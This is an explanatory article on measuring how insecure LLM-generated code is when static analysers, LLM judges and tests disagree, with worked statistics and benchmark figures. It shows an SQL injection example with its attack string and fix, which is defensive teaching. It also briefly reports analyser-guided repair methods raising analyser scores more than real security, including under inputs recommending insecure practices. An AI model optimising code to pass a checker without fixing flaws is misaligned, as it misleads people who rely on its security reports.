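# Measuring insecure AI-generated code when vulnerability detectors disagree

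## What it means to call generated code insecure

Large language models (LLMs) write a growing share of software, and researchers have tried to measure how much of that code is insecure. A typical study gives a model a set of programming tasks, collects the programs it writes and labels each one secure or insecure. The share labelled insecure is the insecurity rate; some papers instead report the share labelled secure, called the security pass rate. The labels come from a detector, commonly one of four kinds: a static analyser, which looks for flaws in code without running it; an LLM judge, which is asked whether the program is secure; a human reviewer; or a set of tests that attack the program while it runs. Detectors often disagree about the same program, so the rate depends on the choice of detector as well as on the code.

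The word "insecure" is part of the problem. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* discourages using "insecure" in the names of entries because the word does not indicate the actual error. The glossary also distinguishes a weakness, which is a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, from the vulnerability itself, which is a flaw that somebody can exploit, causing harm.

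### One function and its repair

The Python function below looks up a user in a database. It is based on an example in *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the help page for one rule of CodeQL, GitHub's analyser. In this example, anyone can run the function by visiting an address on a public website.

```python
def show_user(request):
    name = request.GET["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % name
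    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(query)
        return cursor.fetchone()
```

The third line inserts the visitor's input, unchanged, into a command in SQL, the language of databases. This works for an ordinary name. But a visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is true of every row. The function then returns the first user in the table. This flaw is SQL injection, number 89 on the CWE list.

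The repair is to send the command and the value separately, as a parameterised query:

```python
        cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", [name])
```

Here `%s` is a placeholder, and the database library does the quoting. GitHub's page also shows a third version, easily mistaken for the repair, that passes the value separately but leaves quotation marks around the placeholder. GitHub marks this version as vulnerable too, because the library adds its own quotation marks, which conflict with the programmer's.

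### What each detector examines

A static analyser examines the text of `show_user`. Depending on the tool, it reports either the use of string formatting to build the SQL query or the path `name` takes from the web request to the database.

An LLM judge receives the function in a prompt, often with a description of the task, and writes a verdict. The verdict doesn't follow a fixed rule, so it can change with the model, the prompt and the definition of "secure" in the prompt. Judges appeal to researchers partly because a fixed list of rules doesn't limit what they can check. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) added GPT-4o as a judge after finding that CodeQL covered only some of the 25 CWEs it set out to check.

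Human reviewers read the same lines but can also ask about things outside the file, such as who can reach the page and what the table holds. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 generated samples to produce human-validated labels. This method is usually limited by the time reviewing takes.

The wording of the code doesn't matter in an executed test. The tester sets up a small `users` table, calls `show_user` with the attack string and checks whether a row comes back. *CWEval* (2025) is a benchmark of this type, with 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in five programming languages. Its designers wrote a secure solution and at least one insecure solution for each task, and made sure that both were compatible with the tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, notes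 as an advantage that a program fails only when it behaves insecurely under the attack input, and never for resembling a bad pattern. However, a test tries only the attacks that somebody thought to write.

### How static analysers work

The simplest analysers match patterns. Bandit, an open-source tool for Python, parses a file into a syntax tree, a nested outline of its statements and expressions, and runs a list of small checks over it. The relevant check for `show_user` is B608. According to Bandit's *B608* page, it looks for strings that resemble SQL statements and are built with an operation such as `%`, `+`, `.format()` or an f-string. Bandit reports a match with low confidence, or medium confidence if the string is passed directly to `execute`. `show_user` stores the formatted string in a variable first, so the finding stays at low confidence, and a researcher who keeps only findings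 of medium confidence or higher will miss it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used this threshold when feeding Bandit's reports back to models for repair.

B608 does not trace where `name` came from, so it flags the same line even when the value is a hard-coded constant. It does not flag GitHub's third version, the one with the stray quotation marks, because that version does not build a string.

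Taint analysis supplies the missing history by tracking untrusted ("tainted") data through a program. Semgrep, an analyser whose rules look much like the code they match, supports this as well as plain pattern matching, and its *Taint analysis overview* defines the terms. A source is where untrusted data enters, here `request.GET["name"]`. A sink is an operation where such data can do damage, here `cursor.execute`. Assignments and string formatting carry the taint from source to sink. A sanitiser is a step that makes the data harmless, such as converting it to a whole number when the program expects one. The tool reports a finding when tainted data reaches a sink with no sanitiser in between. In the parameterised version, `name` still reaches `execute`, but as the second argument, so the rule must specify only the first argument, the SQL text, as the sink to avoid flagging the corrected code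 too.

CodeQL extends this idea by turning the source code into a database and computing a data-flow graph from it. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes the graph's nodes as program elements that carry values and its edges as the ways a value can move between them. Ordinary data flow follows a value only while it stays the same, so in `show_user` it would not connect `name` to `query`, which is a different string. Taint tracking adds an edge wherever one value derives from another, so it can follow `name` through `query` to the application's database.

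Detectors also differ in how far they trace data through a program. Local analysis stays inside a single function, while global analysis follows values between functions but takes more time and memory. CodeQL offers both. Semgrep tracks taint across functions only in its paid version, so if a model had moved the call to `execute` into a helper function, the free version would have missed the injection.

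Whether CodeQL flags code also depends on what counts as a source. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* lists predefined classes of sources for data from remote network inputs and of sinks for SQL execution. The SQL injection rule has nothing to connect in a file that contains neither. One programmer found that Bandit flagged a function that assembled an SQL string from its arguments and returned it, but CodeQL did not. In the exchange that followed, GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, the CodeQL team replied that code which only creates and returns a string is, in isolation, completely safe. To count as an injection, the string has to contain user-controlled data and flow to a place that executes it. After the programmer supplied more context, it emerged that CodeQL also had no model of the data frames in pandas, the Python library involved.

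This matters for generated code because in many benchmarks the model writes a single function with no web server around it. If the task had been to write `find_user(cursor, name)`, the file would contain no network source, so CodeQL would have no path to report. Bandit would still flag the formatted string. GitHub offers a setting that adds local sources to the remote ones, but only for Java/Kotlin and C#.

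Neither approach guarantees correct results. MITRE's *CWE-89* entry notes that a static analyser can raise a false alarm when it fails to recognise proper input validation, and can miss SQL that runs inside a library whose code it does not have. Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* explains that the tool considers every potential execution path, including some that can never occur, and tells users to "Expect both false positives and false negatives." Some researchers run two tools to offset these gaps. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026), for example, combines Bandit's pattern matching with CodeQL's data-flow analysis on generated Python.

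### Four questions behind one word

Even a perfect tool would need to know which question to answer. MITRE's CWE-89 entry includes a PHP program that fetches a message by its number, and a Python version of it separates four questions that studies often run together:

```python
def show_message(request):
    msg_id = int(request.GET["id"])
    query = "SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE id = %d" % msg_id
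    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(query)
        return cursor.fetchone()
```

Suppose that a benchmark set this task to elicit SQL injection.

| Question | Answer for `show_message` |
|---|---|
| Does the code match a risky pattern? | Yes. It builds an SQL string by formatting. |
| Does it contain the CWE that the task targets? | No. `int()` rejects anything that is not a number, so no SQL gets through. |
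| Does it contain any weakness? | Yes. It never checks whether the visitor may read the message (CWE-285). |
| Can an attacker exploit it in its setting? | On a public notice board, no. On a site with private mailboxes, yes. |

Different checks on the same program can disagree even when each works as designed. Bandit flags this program, but it passes an injection test and a taint rule that lists `int()` as a sanitiser. A careful reviewer would want to know what kind of site the program belongs to.

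Published studies also differ in which of these meanings they measure. Counting Bandit findings measures how often code matches insecure patterns. *CWEval* measures whether code contains the target CWE, since each of its security tests checks for the one weakness behind the task. *Security of LLM-generated Code* comes closer to measuring "any weakness", but it checks only for the 25 CWEs on its list. Lunghi and colleagues aimed to measure exploitability, so they instructed their LLM judge to call a program secure if it contained no vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task.

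Code that matches an insecure pattern often can't be exploited in practice. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 static analysers and concluded that the vulnerabilities they detect are rarely exploitable. Sometimes the task requires the insecure pattern. Lunghi and colleagues describe BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications. Its specification requires the server to listen on all network addresses so that the tests can reach it, but a Semgrep rule flags that setting.

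In other cases, whether the code is insecure depends on a setting that the code doesn't show. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, show a generated function that runs a shell script supplied by the caller. CodeQL doesn't flag it, and they count this as a missed command injection (CWE-78) because the function never checks the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run the provided backup script. The flaw is serious if the script's name comes from a web form, but if only an administrator can call the function, it is hard to say what an attacker gains.

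### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts they have decided to treat as correct. Take 100 programs, with invented numbers:

| | Reference: insecure | Reference: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Detector does not flag | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Recall is the share of truly insecure programs that the detector flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are truly insecure, here 30 of 45, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of truly secure programs that the detector flags, here 15 of 60, or 25%. The detector reports an insecurity rate of 45%, compared with 40% in the reference, because its 15 false alarms outnumber its 10 misses.

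Precision, unlike the other two measures, changes with the share of programs that are insecure, even if the detector behaves the same way. If the same detector checks 1,000 programs of which only 100 are insecure, it flags 75 of the insecure ones and 225 of the secure ones, so its precision drops to 25%.

The detector and the reference agree on 75 of the 100 programs, but some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. If the detector flagged 45% of programs at random and the reference marked 40% insecure, both would label a program insecure 18% of the time (0.45 × 0.40) and secure 33% of the time (0.55 × 0.60), for 51% agreement by chance. Kappa divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better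 than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse which of two sets of ratings looks more consistent. When Hermann and colleagues sorted papers for their survey, two of them agreed on 88.7% of the first titles, with a kappa of 0.558. They agreed on 86% of a first batch of abstracts, but kappa was higher, at 0.685. The two figures for the titles imply chance agreement of about 74%. Most titles were plainly irrelevant, so two people who rejected nearly everything would have agreed most of the time.

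Mistakes in the reference labels distort all of these measures. A vulnerability dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, labels one function as CWE-89 (SQL injection) because it builds a query with `"... WHERE gameID = %d;" % game`. In Python, `%d` accepts only numbers, so a string containing SQL would raise an error before it reached the database. A detector that correctly doesn't flag this function is counted as having missed a vulnerability.

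### What to count

An insecurity rate also needs a unit. Suppose `show_user` could take the name from either the web address or a submitted form, and used it in both a SELECT and an UPDATE. That is one insecure program with two dangerous lines and four routes from a source to a sink. Semgrep would report two findings, since it shows only one route for each sink. In *Counting Bugs is Harder Than You Think*, Black (2011), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks whether two sources that call two sinks make one, two or four bugs. In his slides on an exercise with real analysers, *Problems Counting Weaknesses from Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE)*, he argues that "one weakness" has no well-defined meaning in most production code. He estimates that only an eighth to a third of weaknesses are simple enough to count cleanly. Even a weakness's location can be unclear,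 as with the access check that `show_message` lacks, which is not on any line.

The unit of counting can determine which model looks worse. Suppose two models each write 100 programs. The first produces 10 insecure programs with five findings each, and the second produces 30 with one finding each. The second model looks three times as bad when we count insecure programs (30% against 10%), but the first looks worse when we count findings (50 against 30). Dividing by lines of code makes the result depend on program length too, so a model that pads its programs with harmless lines gets a lower rate.

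Finally, researchers must decide which programs to count. Dai and colleagues show a case in which CodeGuard+, a technique for making models write safer code, left only the import statements and the function's declaration. The function does nothing, but it passes every security check and raises the security score. *CWEval* records both whether each program works and whether it is secure, which lets researchers exclude nonfunctional programs from the count.

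## How detector errors change a reported rate

Even after a study has settled what to count, its reported insecurity rate depends on how many programs are insecure, how often the detector misses them, and how often it flags secure ones.

### The formula

Let p be the true insecurity rate, under whichever definition of "insecure" the study has chosen, and let q be the rate that the detector reports. Insecure programs make up a share p of the total, and the detector flags a fraction of them equal to its recall. Secure programs make up the other 1 − p, and it flags a fraction of those equal to its false positive rate. Adding the two groups of flagged programs gives

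q = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

For the earlier example of 100 programs, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45, which matches the 45 programs flagged.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the same equation for medical tests in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models that grade answers. A researcher who knows both error rates can solve the equation for p.

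### Three detectors on the same programs

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 400 of them are insecure, a true rate of 40%. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Insecure programs flagged (of 400) | Secure programs flagged (of 600) | Reported rate | Programs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 10% | 140 | 60 | 20% | 68% |
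| B | 55% | 30% | 220 | 180 | 40% | 64% |
| C | 95% | 85% | 380 | 510 | 89% | 47% |

Detector B reports exactly the true rate, but only because the 180 insecure programs it misses are offset by 180 secure programs it wrongly flags. Detector A labels more programs correctly than B does, yet it reports only half the true rate.

Machine learning researchers call this way of estimating a total "classify and count". *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) notes that misclassifications can cancel out, but describes the method as systematically flawed for any imperfect classifier. Near-matches like B's occur in practice. Firouzi and Ghafari found that 61% of their samples were secure, and Semgrep labelled 60% secure, although only 65% of its verdicts were correct.

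A detector reports the correct rate only when its misses, (1 − recall) × p, equal its false alarms, false positive rate × (1 − p), where p is the true rate. This happens at a true rate of 40% for B, about 13% for A and about 94% for C. Below that point a detector overstates the rate, and above it the detector understates it. B would report 32.5% for a safer model with a true rate of 10%, and 47.5% for a less safe one with a true rate of 70%. So checking a detector's total against human labels on one model does little to establish whether its total will be right for the next.

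The formula also limits the rates a detector can report. The reported rate q equals the false positive rate when every program is secure and recall when every program is insecure. As long as C's error rates stay the same, C therefore reports a rate between 85% and 95% for any model.

### Why gaps between models shrink

In many studies, which model has the lower rate is more important than the rate itself. A detector's errors matter less for this comparison to the extent that they affect both models equally.

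If a second model has a true rate of 30%, 10 points better than the first, detector A reports 20% for the first model and 17.5% for the second. B reports 40% and 37.5%, and C reports 89% and 88%. All three rank the models correctly, but the 10-point gap shrinks to 2.5 points under A and B, and to 1 point under C.

To see why, write out the formula for each model and subtract:

q₁ − q₂ = (recall − false positive rate) × (p₁ − p₂)

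The factor in front, Youden's J, is 0.25 for both A and B and 0.10 for C. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge as a linear filter that scales every true difference by this factor. When recall equals the false positive rate, the factor is zero and, as Edwards and colleagues note, the observed rate carries no information about the true one. For example, a detector that flags half of all programs at random reports 50% for every model. If recall is lower than the false positive rate, the factor is negative and the ranking of models reverses.

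Sampling noise is more likely to reverse the order of two models when the measured gap between them is smaller. If a study drew 1,000 independent programs from each model and used a perfect detector, it would almost never rank these two models in the wrong order. It would do so about 8% of the time with detector A, about 13% with B and about 24% with C.

Detector errors also distort percentage improvements. If a new training method halves the true rate from 40% to 20%, A reports a fall from 20% to 15%, a cut of a quarter, and B reports a fall from 40% to 35%, a cut of an eighth. False positives cause this distortion. With A's recall and no false positives, a detector would report a fall from 14% to 7%, still a halving. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate vaccine effectiveness. In the simulations of *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with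 an application to Covid-19*, tests that missed some cases barely changed the estimated effect, provided they missed cases equally often in both groups and produced no false positives. A false positive rate of just 1% always made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

The best detector for estimating a rate may not be the best one for ranking models. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses from language models, of which 8.3% broke safety rules. The first judge had a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 15%; the second had 57% and 8%. The second judge was right more often (90% of responses against 85%), and its estimate of the violation rate was closer to the truth, at about 12% against about 20%. But it preserves only 49% of any true gap between models, while the first preserves 61%. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, choosing the judge with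 the highest J found the best one for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% when choosing by accuracy.

Gaps between models also shrink in real data on code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep, with its security-audit rules, and Bandit on working Python programs from several models. On the BaxBench web applications, executed attacks succeeded against 61.2% of Qwen2.5-72B's programs and 41.0% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's, a gap of about 20 points. The analysers flagged 37.3% and 34.3%, a gap of 3 points. On SecEvalPlus, a set of short programming tasks with security tests, a 25-point gap between DeepSeek and a smaller Qwen model shrank to 2.4 points with the analysers.

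### When errors differ between models

So far we have assumed that the detector has the same recall and false positive rate for every model. Collot and colleagues state this assumption and warn that a judge may favour some models. For static analysers, the assumption can also fail because models produce different kinds of flaws, and an analyser detects some kinds better than others.

As *SPLASH* (2026) explains, analysers are good at finding dangerous code that is present, but a flaw that consists of a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Suppose that an analyser flags 80% of the programs whose flaw has a recognisable pattern, 10% of those whose flaw is a missing check and 10% of secure programs. These rates are the same whichever model wrote the code. Model 1 mostly forgets checks, while Model 2 mostly writes flaws of the recognisable kind. (These numbers are also invented.)

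| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure, with a recognisable pattern | 100 (80 flagged) | 200 (160 flagged) |
| Insecure, with a missing check | 300 (30 flagged) | 100 (10 flagged) |
| Secure | 600 (60 flagged) | 700 (70 flagged) |
| True insecurity rate | 40% | 30% |
| Reported insecurity rate | 17% | 24% |

Model 1's true rate of insecure code is 10 points higher than Model 2's, but its reported rate is 7 points lower, so it ranks first. The analyser's recall is 27.5% on Model 1's insecure programs and about 57% on Model 2's, purely because the two models produce different mixes of flaws. With everything else unchanged, the ranking would be wrong whenever recall on Model 1's insecure programs fell below 45%. A larger sample wouldn't correct the ranking and would only make the wrong order look more certain.

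False positives can produce the same result. On RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions, Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep or Bandit flagged 89.6% of DeepSeek's working programs and 76.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's. Their LLM judge, GPT-5.1, reversed the order, labelling 45.5% of DeepSeek's programs insecure and 58.0% of Qwen's. If we take the judge's labels as the reference, the published figures imply that the analysers had 94% recall and an 86% false positive rate on DeepSeek's code, compared with 81% and 71% on Qwen's. The judge also makes mistakes, so this doesn't establish which model is safer. But if each detector beat chance and had the same error rates for both models, their rankings would agree, apart from sampling noise.

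One Semgrep rule may show how such a difference arises. It flags requests to web addresses that a program computes as it runs, and many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. In an experiment where Semgrep checked the code line by line during generation, the rule flagged 73 of DeepSeek's programs and none from either Qwen model. Perhaps the Qwen models made their requests through a library that the rule doesn't cover.

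Some apparent reversals between detectors come from the choice of denominator. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested SVEN and SafeCoder, two methods of training models to write safer code, on Python completion tasks. CodeQL 2.15.4 rated 66.3% of SVEN's outputs secure and 64.8% of SafeCoder's, while a GPT-4o judge rated 7.0% of SVEN's secure and 10.1% of SafeCoder's. These percentages include requests that produced no program. Among the programs the models wrote, CodeQL flagged about 16% of SVEN's and 12% of SafeCoder's, so SafeCoder ranks ahead under both detectors.

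LLM judges can also reverse a ranking. The clearest measured case comes from exam questions, where the right answers are known. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower, and Gemma 4 scored it 11.5 points lower. Both 95% confidence intervals for the difference were entirely below zero. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so it could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied and the judges' error rates showed no clear difference between them, but both judges still confidently scored Gemma 3 about 4 points lower.

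Errors can be uneven because a model acting as a judge tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company. They recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it marks. The size of these effects may not carry over from multiple-choice questions to code, but the advice applies to any detector.

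A detector's error rates can also differ between two versions of the same model, particularly if one version was improved using that detector. Lunghi and colleagues tested a method called Steering, which deletes a line as soon as Semgrep flags it and passes the warning to the model. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and were flagged by neither analyser from 10.0% to 57.1%. The share that worked and that the LLM judge rated secure rose much less, from 52.5% to 64.4%. Across four analyser-guided methods and three models, the analysers showed a significant improvement in all 12 comparisons and the judge in only two. Removing the patterns that an analyser recognises leaves behind the flaws it misses, so its recall on the remaining insecure programs can fall.

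Tessa and colleagues suspected a similar problem with PromSec, a repair method that rewrites code until an analyser finds no more weaknesses. They altered its inputs in nine ways, including adding comments that recommended insecure practices. Bandit's security score rose with all nine changes, from 88% to as much as 98%.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Checking one detector against another can miss errors, because both can be wrong about the same programs. In the extreme case, running detector A twice gives the same verdict on every program, so Cohen's kappa is 1, but 32% of the verdicts are still wrong.

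Two detectors that each had A's error rates but made errors independently would agree on 71% of the 1,000 programs. They would agree on 68% by chance, so kappa would be 0.09. Independent detectors of this quality can't agree much more often than chance, because each one's results are only weakly related to whether a program is vulnerable. A high kappa therefore means either that both detectors are good or that they make the same mistakes, and kappa alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

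How much a second detector helps also depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Of the 800 programs that A leaves unflagged, 260 (about 33%) are insecure. If an independent detector with the same error rates also leaves a program unflagged, the chance that the program is insecure drops to 26%, but it stays at 33% if the second detector is a copy of A.

Some real analysers are near-copies of each other. GitLab's *SAST analyzer deprecation and removal instructions* describes moving rules out of older analysers so that Semgrep can replace them, and GitLab's *Import bandit ruleset from sast rules* does this with a set of Bandit rules. Comparing Bandit with a Semgrep scanner built this way partly means comparing rules with themselves. Lunghi and colleagues note that their versions of Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks, including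 `eval` and unsafe XML parsing. Each tool flagged 90.0% of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs before Steering, which used only Semgrep's warnings, and 31.1% afterwards. Because the tools share these rules, the drop in Bandit's rate is weak additional evidence of improvement.

Tools with separate rules can still miss the same vulnerabilities. *Broken by Default* (2026) examined 90 findings, confirmed by the Z3 theorem prover, in AI-generated C and Python code. Semgrep, running all its rulesets, and Bandit together caught two, both because the code happened to contain the risky function `strcat`. CodeQL 2.25.1, with its extended security queries, caught none. All three tools missed the other 88, so measuring only their agreement on those programs would have shown no problem.

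Language models add a different kind of detector to the panel, but their errors may not be independent of one another. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models overlapped more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. A secure-or-insecure verdict has only one wrong answer, so the relevant measure there is how often two models misjudge the same program. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

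Medical statisticians have studied this problem because they often have to assess tests without a perfect test to compare them with. One approach, latent class modelling, estimates each test's accuracy from the pattern of results across several tests. Its basic form assumes that the tests err independently among patients with the same true condition. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons this assumption may fail: tests may measure the same substance, or all of them may do worse on mild cases. Similarly, code analysers may share a rule, and a subtle flaw may be hard for any detector to find. When errors overlap like this, the basic model overestimates how well the tests identify people with and without the condition, according to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory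 Methods*.

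## Tests of static analysers on code with known vulnerabilities

Researchers usually estimate an analyser's recall and false positive rate by running it on code with known vulnerabilities. These estimates vary widely depending on where the code came from and what the researchers count as a detection.

### How benchmarks are built

A synthetic suite consists of small programs written as tests. In the Juliet Test Suite, part of a collection run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), security experts added the flaws by hand. Version 1.2 of the OWASP Benchmark, from the web security non-profit OWASP, has 2,740 Java test cases, of which 1,415 contain an exploitable vulnerability and 1,325 only appear to. Because the designers know the right answer for every case, researchers can use such a suite to measure a tool's recall and false positive rate, and to see which kinds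 of flaw the tool handles. The results don't show how often the tool finds those flaws in ordinary software.

To test analysers on real flaws, researchers use CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in released software. A CVE record often leads to the commit, or saved code change, that fixed the problem. Researchers label the version before the commit vulnerable and the version after it fixed. Preparing these test cases takes a lot of work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, spent 13.5 person-months collecting 165 CVEs and another three person-months cross-checking where each vulnerability was.

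As a compromise, testers can inject flaws into a real program, so that the surrounding code is realistic and the flaws' locations are known. NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI report* (2023) describes an exercise that used both real and injected bugs. The tools' effectiveness varied widely with the test case and with the class and complexity of the bug. Magma, a set of C programs, comes closer to real conditions by reinserting old, publicly reported bugs into the latest version of each program.

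Most analysers never undergo a large test. Hermann and colleagues surveyed evaluations of 246 analysers and found that benchmarks made of complete projects most often contained five to nine projects. Researchers usually assembled their own set and rarely explained the selection. NIST's collection, the most reused, appeared in 17 papers, and the OWASP Benchmark appeared in three. Only 39 papers reported recall, nine reported a false positive rate, and one reported Youden's J, which determines how much of a true gap between models appears in an analyser's results.

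### Synthetic scores and real vulnerabilities

Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, note that many evaluations on synthetic flaws had reported detection rates of around 80%. Infer, Meta's analyser, had found 79% of the flaws in four categories of the Juliet test suite. They then ran six tools on 27 real C programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The tools were Flawfinder 2.0.11, Cppcheck 2.3, Infer 0.14.0, CodeChecker 6.12.0, CodeQL 2.1.3 and an unnamed commercial tool. They checked whether each tool flagged the affected functions, using several scoring rules, some stricter than others. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities.

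Li and colleagues tested seven static analysers for Java, including CodeQL 2.10.2, Semgrep 0.108.0 and SonarQube 9.5.0. The tools did well on the OWASP Benchmark, but individually they detected only 12.7% of 165 CVEs.

*PyFlow* (2026) has the most useful comparison for Python. It introduces a new analyser and runs eight existing ones, in their default configurations, on two benchmarks from an earlier study. The synthetic benchmark has 120 vulnerable programs written by the language model DeepSeek-V3, each at least 80 lines long, and a hand-repaired version of each. The real-world benchmark has 108 CVEs from 62 open-source projects, with patched versions for 98. A detection on the real code counts only if the tool reports the right type of vulnerability in the right method, and a report on a patched version counts as a false positive. The false positive rates below are calculated from the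 published recall and precision.

| Tool | Recall, synthetic | Recall, real CVEs | False positive rate, synthetic | False positive rate, real CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit 1.8.0 | 40.0% | 27.8% | about 17% | about 20% |
| Bearer 1.49.0 | 59.2% | 35.2% | about 23% | about 23% |
| CodeQL 2.20.0 | 40.8% | 31.8% | about 8% | about 13% |
| Dlint 0.16.0 | 49.2% | 26.9% | 0% | about 11% |
| Semgrep 1.101.0 | 65.8% | 40.7% | about 13% | about 23% |
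| Snyk 1.1293.1 | 70.5% | 11.9% | about 7% | about 3% |

The synthetic scores don't even rank the tools reliably. Snyk had the highest recall of the eight on the synthetic programs and the second lowest on the real ones. DevSkim and Pysa, which are not in the table, found little on either. Semgrep's J falls from about 0.5 on the synthetic programs to about 0.2 on the real ones. A true 10-point gap between two models would therefore be measured as about 5 points if the synthetic figures applied to their code, and as less than 2 if the real ones did.

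Part of the explanation is that synthetic flaws are simple. Lipp and colleagues point out that people and injection tools usually create them by changing a single instruction, such as by letting a loop read one element past the end of an array. Synthetic suites also contain fewer types of weakness. The OWASP Benchmark has 11, while Li's CVEs have 37. Tools can also miss types of weakness that they have rules for. Li and colleagues compared the types the tools had rules for with the types they detected in real projects, and put the overstatement of coverage at 90.5%.

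Precision on a benchmark is an even worse guide to real projects than recall is, because vulnerable code is much rarer in real projects. A tool with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% would have a precision of about 90% on the OWASP Benchmark, where about half the cases are vulnerable. On the 55,203 functions in Lipp's programs, its precision would be under 3% if each of the 192 vulnerabilities were in a different function.

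### Combining tools

Different tools find different flaws, so one way to miss fewer is to run several and count a program as insecure if any of them flags it. Lipp and colleagues found that combining analysers cut the share of missed vulnerabilities from 47–80% to 30–69%. However, the share of flagged functions also rose by about 15 percentage points, which added roughly 8,300 functions to check on their benchmark. In Java, the seven tools in Li's study together found 29.1% of the CVEs.

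A rise in recall alone is weak evidence that a combination is better, because adding a tool can never lower recall, and even a tool that flagged functions at random would raise it. To measure an insecurity rate better, a combination must raise recall by more than it raises the false positive rate. The extra functions flagged in Lipp's study give only a rough idea of whether this happens, because nobody checked whether they were safe.

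### What counts as a detection

If a file contains a known SQL injection on line 80 and an analyser flags line 20, the analyser may have reported the start of the same data flow or something unrelated. In *SAGA*, Marquer, Bianculli and Briand (2026) measured how much this ambiguity affects tools' scores. They collected 108 vulnerabilities in Python packages, identified the vulnerable lines by hand and scored four existing tools in two ways. Under strict matching, a tool had to flag exactly those lines. Under relaxed matching, any alert in the vulnerable code counted, up to the number of vulnerable lines.

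| Tool | Recall, strict | Recall, relaxed | Recall with custom rules, relaxed (38 vulnerabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit 1.7.5 | 11.8% | 59.7% | 76.7% |
| Semgrep 1.52.0, free version | 3.4% | 28.6% | 72.1% |
| Joern 4.0.402 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 81.4% |
| Pysa 0.9.25 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 18.6% |

Bandit's recall is five times as high under relaxed matching as under strict matching, and Joern, which finds nothing under strict matching, finds more than Semgrep under relaxed matching. The strict figures are probably too low, because tools can legitimately report different points on the same path. For example, Pysa may report any line between the source and the sink, whereas Marquer and colleagues marked the sink. The relaxed figures are probably too high, especially for a tool that raises many alerts. Only 14% of Bandit's alerts counted as correct even under relaxed matching.

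The last column shows that the results also depend heavily on the rules. Semgrep's recall rose to 72.1% after a developer spent three months writing new rules for a sample of 38 vulnerabilities. Many of the original misses therefore came from missing rules rather than inherent limits of the tool. However, the developer knew what the rules had to find, so these scores don't predict performance on unfamiliar code. The same caution applies to SAGA, the analyser that the study introduces. It found all 108 vulnerabilities with one false positive, but the study's first author had matched each vulnerability to a suitable definition and annotated the relevant code beforehand.

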